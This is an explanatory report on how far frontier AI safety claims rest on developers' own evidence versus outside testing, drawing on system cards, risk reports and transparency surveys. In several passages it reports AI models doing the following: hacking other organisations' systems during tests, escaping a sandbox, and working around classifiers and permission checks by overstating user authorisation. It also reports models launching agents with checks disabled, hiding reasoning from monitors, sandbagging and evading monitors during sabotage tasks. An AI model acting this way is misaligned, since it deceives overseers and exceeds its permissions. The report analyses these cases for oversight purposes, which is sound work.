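# Self-reported and independently observed evidence for frontier AI safety claims

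## Safety claims and who observes the evidence for them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Few companies build such systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from eight: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. These developers train the models, test them and decide when to release them. They also write most of what the public can read about the models' safety.

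Some claims about AI can be checked without trusting the company that makes them. When an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, they came with proofs that mathematicians could check. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares those results with a series of disclosures from the same summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing. In a *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz points out that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The verification gap is the difference between what a company has promised or claimed and what anyone outside it can check. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing center and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, thinks the gap is widening because AI capabilities are growing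 rapidly and the capacity to check them is not.

Developers make safety claims in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic argument about the risks of a developer's models and practices, and often covers unreleased models. In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal to work towards, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

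Two of the outside bodies are government institutes that test models before release: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Among private evaluators, METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names these four as its first embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Brundage and colleagues, however, most outside assessment relies on public information and on products that anyone can use.

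### Three kinds of claim

A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model or a company's practice that bears on safety and that evidence can test. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify, because no finding could count against it. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a similar definition in September 2026. OpenAI adds that a claim should come with the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Its definition mentions only assertions about a model, but OpenAI also wants assessors to ask, when they review a safety case, whether its teams followed the conditions they had set.

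Capability claims concern what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw unaided. One success shows that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

Safeguard claims concern measures that stop people from misusing those capabilities, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. The evidence is lopsided here too. A single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) refutes the claim that a safeguard always holds. If a team spends a week looking for a jailbreak and finds none, that shows only that the safeguard withstood that team's efforts for a week. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside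 evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

The remaining claims are practice claims, which concern what the company does internally, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment or how it responds to worrying behaviour. Prompting a model can't test these, so an outsider needs to see records, interview staff or work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and that some of the most severe may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. Still, the best-known of the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI model compromised the AI hosting company Hugging Face, arose much earlier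 in development than the final version that outside testers have usually received.

### Five questions about a piece of evidence

Self-reported evidence is evidence that the developer produced, selected and published itself. Independently observed evidence comes from someone outside the developer who could have reported a different result. Much evidence falls between the two, because a test may involve several people and the developer may control only some of its stages. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and five questions help to judge how independent a result is.

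The designer of a test picks the tasks, the comparison and the score that counts as dangerous. A developer acting in good faith can still write a test that is too easy to reveal a problem. OpenAI describes the outside testing it has supported since GPT-4 as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. Brundage and colleagues would make this a rule, so that auditors can set the metrics and criteria rather than merely validate the approach a company has already chosen. Habit can shape a test as well as motive, and some evaluations grew out of the marketing of new models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complaining that these evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world". Syphard said that many do not measure how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another.

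The result of a safety evaluation can depend on who ran it and what access they had. Access ranges from the public product to the model's full internals. The same questions can produce opposite results depending on whether the model's safeguards are on. How much the developer can see of the evaluator also matters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it is difficult to trust their independence or their results. One possible reason is that a company that can read the test questions could train its next model on them.

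The strength of the evidence also depends on who chose which results to publish. An accurate result misleads if it is the best of ten and the other nine are unpublished. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. OpenAI's principles for assessors, as Constantin describes them, would give labs time to address findings before publication and let them request redactions. These provisions have a legitimate purpose, since attackers can use an unrepaired weakness, but they also give the company some control over what readers see and when.

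An evaluator can refuse funding from frontier labs and still depend on them for access or have personal ties to them. METR has said that it takes no money from these labs, but only a developer can give it an unreleased model to test. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has pointed out that researchers who work through the public product need accounts, which the company can restrict. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures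 and cooling-off periods.

Having others repeat an evaluation catches honest mistakes as well as slanted results. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international network of government evaluators, advises publishing enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* is more specific, listing the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the result. Even fully disclosed results soon go out of date when the developer keeps changing the product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

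### One claim, three tests

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, writes that its new model "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons." Nobody could test this claim as written, because Larch hasn't specified who would be using the model, what its help is compared with, or whether the safeguards are on. Larch then narrows the claim to say that people with no laboratory training plan dangerous procedures no better with the model than with a search engine, even when the safeguards are off. This is a capability claim, and three tests are relevant to it.

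| | In-house test | Contracted test, which Larch summarises | Government test, which the institute publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed it? | Larch's biosecurity staff | A consultancy, within a scope agreed with Larch | The institute |
| Who ran it, with what access? | Larch, with safeguards off and full knowledge of the training data | The consultancy, for two weeks, on an early version with safeguards on | The institute, on the release version, with safeguards on and then off |
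| Who chose what to publish? | Larch | Larch | The institute, after hearing Larch's security objections |
| Who paid, or could withdraw access? | Larch | Larch, which also decides on the next contract | Taxpayers paid; Larch could refuse access to its next model |
| Can anyone repeat it? | No outsider | Only with the consent of Larch and the consultancy | Another government's institute, if Larch admits it |

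In Larch's own test, volunteers using the model score 24% on average and those using a search engine 22%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result deserves some weight because nobody else has yet tested the model with its safeguards off. But a reader of the system card cannot know whether Larch wrote several sets of tasks and reported only the most reassuring one.

The consultancy finds no gain in planning but a clear gain in working out why an experiment has failed. Larch's summary accurately states that outside experts found no significant help with planning, but it leaves out the second finding. The consultancy was free to reach that finding but could not make it public. The public therefore has only Larch's account of the consultancy's test, which is closer to self-report than the phrase "outside experts" suggests. The planning result also leaves open what the model could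 have told the volunteers, since the safeguards were on and they may have gained nothing simply because it refused to answer.

The institute confirms the planning result with the safeguards off, and it publishes the gain in troubleshooting. Readers now have good reason to think that Larch's in-house test was sound but narrow. The evidence supports Larch's careful claim but not its original sentence. If all three teams graded written plans, however, none of them observed whether a volunteer could do the work at a bench, so their agreement is not evidence either way on that question.

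Government testing guarantees little of this. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and two unnamed former officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone will alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Either way, the public learns less from an unpublished government test than it did from Larch's one-line summary.

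### The case for and against self-report

Developers know their systems best. A White House official told Curi in September 2026 that the companies have the most expertise, and Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, concede that company statements can benefit from substantial insider access. They also concede the need for secrecy. Companies already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and publishing how a safeguard works can help people break it. Developers also report bad news. The public knows about the summer's break-ins partly because three companies disclosed them, and Holz credits the companies for doing so.

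The main objection concerns incentives. A developer must judge whether its product is safe enough to release while racing competitors to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even an honest, close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. They add that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and that independent oversight of technologies such as cars and aeroplanes often began only after major disasters. In the American car industry today, a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. Henry Papadatos, who directs the risk-management group SaferAI, said that disclosure by AI companies is "only based on their goodwill".

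The comparison with other industries shows how firms under similar pressure have behaved, but not that any AI developer has misreported a result. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that would gain work from an auditing regime. A stronger point is that outsiders have found safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite some that the British and American institutes identified before release and developers then fixed. OpenAI says the two institutes' work, including work on safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in its systems. Its in-house testing had not led to those improvements, whatever the company's motives.

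The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep a detail from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a vetted outsider under a confidentiality agreement. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and hire specialists to attack their networks. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue, under the motto "trust but verify", that policy should build on the industry's expertise and also provide robust ways to check its safety claims independently.

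The expertise argument is harder to answer, because outsiders need enough skill to check the claims. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, a weakness that affects both in-house and outside tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published in *Scientific American*, Krywko reported that the systems are now evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Money is also short in places. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent director.

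## What developers report about their own models

The system card is usually the longest public account of a model's safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. After an executive summary, it covers the catastrophic risks in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Later chapters cover hacking ability, safeguards, behaviour as an agent, alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), the model's welfare, and general capabilities.

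### Inside a system card

Three weeks later, on September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The table lists five of the main safety claims in the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively.

| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Who ran the tests | Threshold or comparison | What a reader can check |
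|---|---|---|---|
| It has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities | Anthropic | CB-2 | Whether the reasoning holds together; the public version's safeguards stand in the way of repeating the tests |
| It has not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development | Anthropic, with a separate test by METR | A twofold acceleration due to AI | METR's summary, but not Anthropic's internal measures |
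| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic | A verbal scale | The argument in a redacted risk report |
| It shows no sign of being able to develop novel offensive hacking capabilities | Anthropic | None in the summary, which compares scores with earlier models' | How the models compare on the tests that Anthropic reports |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Anthropic; the summary names nobody else | Anthropic's severity level | Anyone can attack the public model, and one success could refute the claim |

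Anthropic made the final judgement on all five claims. The summary mentions outside testing only for the second. METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access through the API that customers use, and set the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text.

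Anthropic writes in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that external evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. That is true, but METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Someone who read only the announcement could easily think METR had checked more than it did.

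The five safety paragraphs in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card contain about 19 claims, if each distinct finding is counted once. Going by the summary and the section headings, outsiders contributed evidence on four of them. Anthropic also ran its own tests on three of the four, which concern the model's effect on AI research, its resistance to jailbreaks for hacking, and its resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). For the fourth, a testing partner observed the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment for a test) and reading files outside it.

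The other 15 or so appear to rest on Anthropic's own work. Another reader would divide the findings differently, and outside specialists may have helped with tests for which the headings do not credit them. Still, the proportion is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

### From a test result to a threshold

Developers have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a score doesn't settle it. A model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Nobody can safely test that directly, so Anthropic uses substitute tasks. For Mythos 5.1, these included designing RNA sequences and making predictions about a virus's protein shell. Staff then had to decide how much skill at RNA design matters for building a weapon, how far a failure on another task offsets it, and what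 the results show together. Developers have the most discretion at this step, because two honest experts could disagree about the same scores.

Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that certain weaknesses kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. It then placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold too, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses. The comparison is reasonable, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over into the second. A series of modest improvements can also add up to crossing a threshold, even if none of them looks decisive.

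One result for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic had tested how well a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, could run a simulated influence campaign. It classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be told apart. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but if a high score can only be inconclusive, the test can no longer warn of danger. Simulated targets would also have been an equally good reason to distrust a low score, and readers can't know whether Anthropic would have raised the problem then.

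The threshold for AI research also requires judgement. Anthropic reports no "sustained" twofold acceleration "attributable" to AI, a finding that depends on how long an acceleration must last and how much of it is credited to the models rather than to extra staff or computing power. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic card, discusses one of the company's autonomy judgements under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

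Anthropic sets its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can change them a few weeks later. Its policy page calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and lists three new versions that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In August, the company described updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. Some revisions probably correct thresholds that were badly set, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show each change.

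Developers don't always use their discretion in their own favour. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a level none of its models had reached before. It judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards, and it announced before launch that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

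OpenAI has since made it easier to see which tests count toward a rating. Its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts evaluations that inform a threshold decision in their own sections, apart from "additional informational assessments". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Knowing which tests counted helps readers understand why the ratings differ, but they also need to know what score would have changed a rating.

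### Risk reports

No test directly measures the risk of catastrophic misalignment, so Anthropic uses a separate document, its *Risk Report* (August 2026), to argue that the risk is low. The argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

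This form lets a critic challenge a particular step. For example, Anthropic gives four grounds for its claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Evaluation awareness is one possible shared reason. If earlier models had behaved well because they recognised their tests, both the experience with them and the new test results would be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists more widespread evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

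Anthropic decided what to redact from the public version of the report, though METR has reviewed the report. The public version shows that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in the summer of 2026. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The disclosures concerned accidents during testing, not scores on a test that Anthropic had designed to measure alignment.

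### What readers are missing

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured how much developers disclose about one kind of test. They compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that they had helped to write. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

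- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test bears on, what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers and how.
- **Elicitation:** the model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompting and tools that testers used to draw out its abilities.
- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
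- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

The cards described OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the card separately against each criterion, all three then settled any differences, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

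The overall tally counts 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives for different kinds of test. Of the 23, 16 were partly or fully met somewhere by at least one company, including eight that were fully met, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the three companies met the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed a company's conclusion about its model's capabilities. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but had not explained how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

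Leaving out a comparison can change how readers interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test.

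OpenAI's system card for o3 illustrates how much the format of a test matters. On a virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version that required models to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had reported its result and format accurately, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, but a reader of the card would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous area.

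The comparison covers three cards, one field and one kind of test, and the researchers think reporting has become more detailed over time. They also chose some of the most detailed cards available, so the scores probably overstate how much the industry disclosed in early 2025. STREAM measures disclosure rather than quality, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. The standard doesn't require companies to publish dangerous details. When security prevents disclosure, a developer can still meet a criterion if an independent party confirms the missing information.

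Developers sometimes mention a test but withhold the result, so readers can't tell whether it found a problem. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google did this repeatedly in its brief model card for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic did it several times even in a 150-page card.

Apart from what the law requires, a developer decides when to publish a card and which versions of a model it covers. Reed and colleagues note that some companies in 2025 had released no report for their flagship models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was already correcting the card on February 6 but did not publish the model's Sabotage Risk Report until February 10. That report covers the danger that the model might undermine its developer's work. Even a delay of a few days matters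 to a customer deciding whether to use the model in its first week.

Cards also change after publication. On the day it added links to the sabotage report, Anthropic changed the wording of a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". It said the new wording matched its original promise. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after release to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to say more about their limitations. Later that month it corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured them. A public changelog shows these revisions, but early readers, including journalists who covered the launch, relied on a version that the developer later revised.

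### What only a developer can report

Some of the most important evidence exists only inside the company. Suppose a developer tries to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks but accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes while working. The model may then learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

Someone who saw only the model's written reasoning would count fewer shortcuts and conclude that its behaviour had improved. A researcher would have to know what the penalty applied to and find shortcuts the model had not mentioned to discover the mistake. An outsider who sees only the finished model has no record of the penalty.

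Developers also see how models behave in daily use. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts these cases at less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and writes that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Outsiders using only the public product could not have produced this estimate, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were monitored, since 0.01% of a hundred million is ten thousand. It also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

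OpenAI similarly used more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work to simulate how Astra would behave. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI writes in the same card that Astra has become harder to monitor. It is better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI told it to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can behave this way, not that it tends to. OpenAI also included a section on monitorability from the UK AISI, which gives the public an account other than the company's own.

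Admissions like these deserve more trust than reassurances because a company has less reason to invent them. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw. Suppose also that developers publish a reassuring test result for 90% of models without the flaw and, because their tests are weak, for 30% of models with it. A reassuring result then raises the probability that the model is free of the flaw from 50% to only 75%. Now suppose that developers admit the flaw in 40% of models that have it and mistakenly report it in 1% of models that don't. An admission then raises the probability of the flaw from 50% to about 98%.

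With the same numbers, silence lowers the probability of the flaw only to about 38%, because most developers with a flawed model would also have stayed silent. A frank admission of one problem is therefore weak evidence about problems the developer has not mentioned. It is some evidence of general honesty, but a developer might also disclose a manageable flaw partly to gain trust, or because it expects someone else to find it.

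An unflattering disclosure can also benefit the company. A Critical rating for hacking is a warning to the public, but it is also a sign to customers that the model is unusually capable. This doesn't make the rating false, but it is a reason to consider what a company gains from an admission before assuming that the admission hurts it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive cites the redacted risk report as part of the company's effort to inform the public about AI risks (Amodei, 2026). He also commits Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who are to verify whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei calls this the key step in making any commitment to slow AI development verifiable. Evaluators with that access could look for incidents that a company left out of its report, which readers of the report cannot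 do.

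## How much published evidence comes from outside the developer

Outsiders contributed evidence on about four of the 19 safety claims in the summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card. Several groups of researchers have surveyed much larger collections of documents, but their results can look contradictory because they counted different things. In one collection of test scores, developers were the only source for fewer than 1% of the results on safety benchmarks. In a survey of nine companies, researchers found no mention of an independent review of any company's safety evaluations.

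### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose that Larch, the invented developer from the first section, publishes a system card describing 60 tests in five risk areas. Outsiders ran six. A consultancy that Larch hired ran four of those six (two on biology, one on deception and one on manipulation), and Larch summarised the results. A government institute ran the other two, both on hacking, and published its own report. Nobody outside Larch tested whether the model could automate AI research. Larch then decided whether the model had crossed each of four thresholds in its safety framework, and asked no outsider to review the decisions.

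| What a reader counts | Total in the card | Any outsider took part | An outsider took part and published its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 60 | 6 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| Risk areas | 5 | 4 (80%) | 1 (20%) |
| Threshold decisions | 4 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Larch could truthfully advertise that outsiders had tested its model in 80% of risk areas, even though they ran only 10% of the tests and checked none of the decisions.

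The share of risk areas with outside evidence falls from 80% to 20% if the consultancy's work is excluded. Whether that work should count is unclear, since the public again has only Larch's summary of it.

The share of tests is also easy to change. If Larch adds 40 automated variants of its own hacking test, the outsiders' share falls from 10% to 6%, although they have done as much work as before. Pages are a worse measure, since a single paragraph may summarise several weeks of outside testing. Counting claims keeps attention on what the evidence is meant to support, although readers may divide the claims differently, as with the Mythos card. The Belfer Center at Harvard has collected 449 outside reports, but a share can't be calculated from that count without a total.

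### Tests that anyone can run

Outside evidence is most plentiful where a tester needs only the public product or a model that anyone can download. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, standard testing software and direct contributions. It labels each result as coming from the developer, an outsider or both working together, based on what the source reported. Of the 49,865 pairings of one model with one benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

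The one party reporting a result is usually an outsider, so that figure is not the share of results that developers report about themselves. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks, which test how well a model carries out tasks using tools. They were the only source for 12.5% of pairs on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The low figure for safety is less reassuring than it looks because it counts a routine score on a public test the same as weeks of expert work. A leaderboard team can run hundreds of models through the same public questions, and each model adds another outside result. Outsiders also can't run many of the tests behind a threshold decision, because those tests use unpublished questions or a version of the model without its safeguards.

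The collection is better evidence of how rarely a reader can compare a developer's score with an outsider's. Developers and outsiders had both reported results for only 180 pairs, or about one in 280. Even these comparisons are often uncertain because the entries omit basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Developers' entries for those pairs contained none of these settings, and outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Across the whole collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one such setting.

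Missing settings also make disagreements hard to interpret. Where several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. In a broader comparison of all pairs with more than one reporting party, scores differed by that much in only 7.2%. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and the organisations may have run the tests differently, so a large gap doesn't show that anyone misreported a score.

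*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, compared the detail in 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with that in 248 sources that appeared after release. It scored coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the results in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

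Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found the documents. They collected developers' reports company by company and gave a zero for each subject a report left out. They found outside papers by searching for the subjects, and a paper that turns up in a search for bias evaluations will nearly always include one. Like STREAM scores, these scores measure disclosure rather than quality.

The study also shows that it can be hard to define which evidence comes from "outside" the developer. Its abstract describes all 248 later sources as third-party, but according to a footnote, 17 came entirely from developers testing their own models. Another 20 came from developers who reported results for both their own and other companies' models, and Reuel and colleagues classified the results for other companies' models as third-party. A rival is outside the developer and could report a different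 result, but it also has a commercial interest in the result.

These figures don't cover evidence about the most severe risks, because the researchers left out reports by the UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which deal with subjects such as biosecurity. The study is more useful for identifying what outsiders can't learn on their own. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing about them. Testing a public model can reveal bias, but not how much its labellers earned.

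Developers choose to leave some of these gaps. Their reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that such reporting was feasible. One employee of a for-profit developer told researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad", and so report nothing. Another said that developers often run only those evaluations that help sell a product, affect business metrics or are compulsory.

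### Outside testing before release

The public mostly relies on developers to disclose whether outsiders tested a model before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. For each company, two researchers separately answered 100 yes-or-no questions about what it had disclosed about its flagship model as of May 2025. They agreed on 89.4% of answers and discussed their disagreements. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information.

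Twelve of the 13 companies had published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of its risks. Those four and Amazon were the only companies to name outsiders they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM had published the code and prompts that would let others repeat a risk evaluation. These figures count companies, so a small firm has the same weight as OpenAI. Companies also got credit for naming their contractors regardless of what the contractors found.

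The average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition used stricter questions and kept only nine of the old ones unchanged, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less. The change in questions has less effect on the participation rate, which also fell. According to the summary on the index's 2025 page, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report about themselves, but only 30% did in 2025.

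More recent evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

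An overall grade is a poor measure of how much evidence comes from outsiders. Most indicators concern other things, and one gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence sheets behind the grades are more informative because they list the outside testers of each company's model.

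Four of the nine companies had named outsiders who tested their flagship model before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing. xAI's model card did not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Google and Meta were among the companies that named no contracted risk evaluators in the 2025 transparency index. A year later, the institute listed three outside testers for Google's model and eight for Meta's. The two surveys asked different questions, but disclosure at both companies has probably improved.

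The institute looked separately for independent reviews of a developer's own safety evaluations, in which an outsider checks whether the developer ran its tests properly, reported them accurately and drew reasonable conclusions. Such a review bears more directly on the threshold decisions described in the last section than another test would. The evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. METR's later review of Anthropic's August risk report comes closer to this kind of review.

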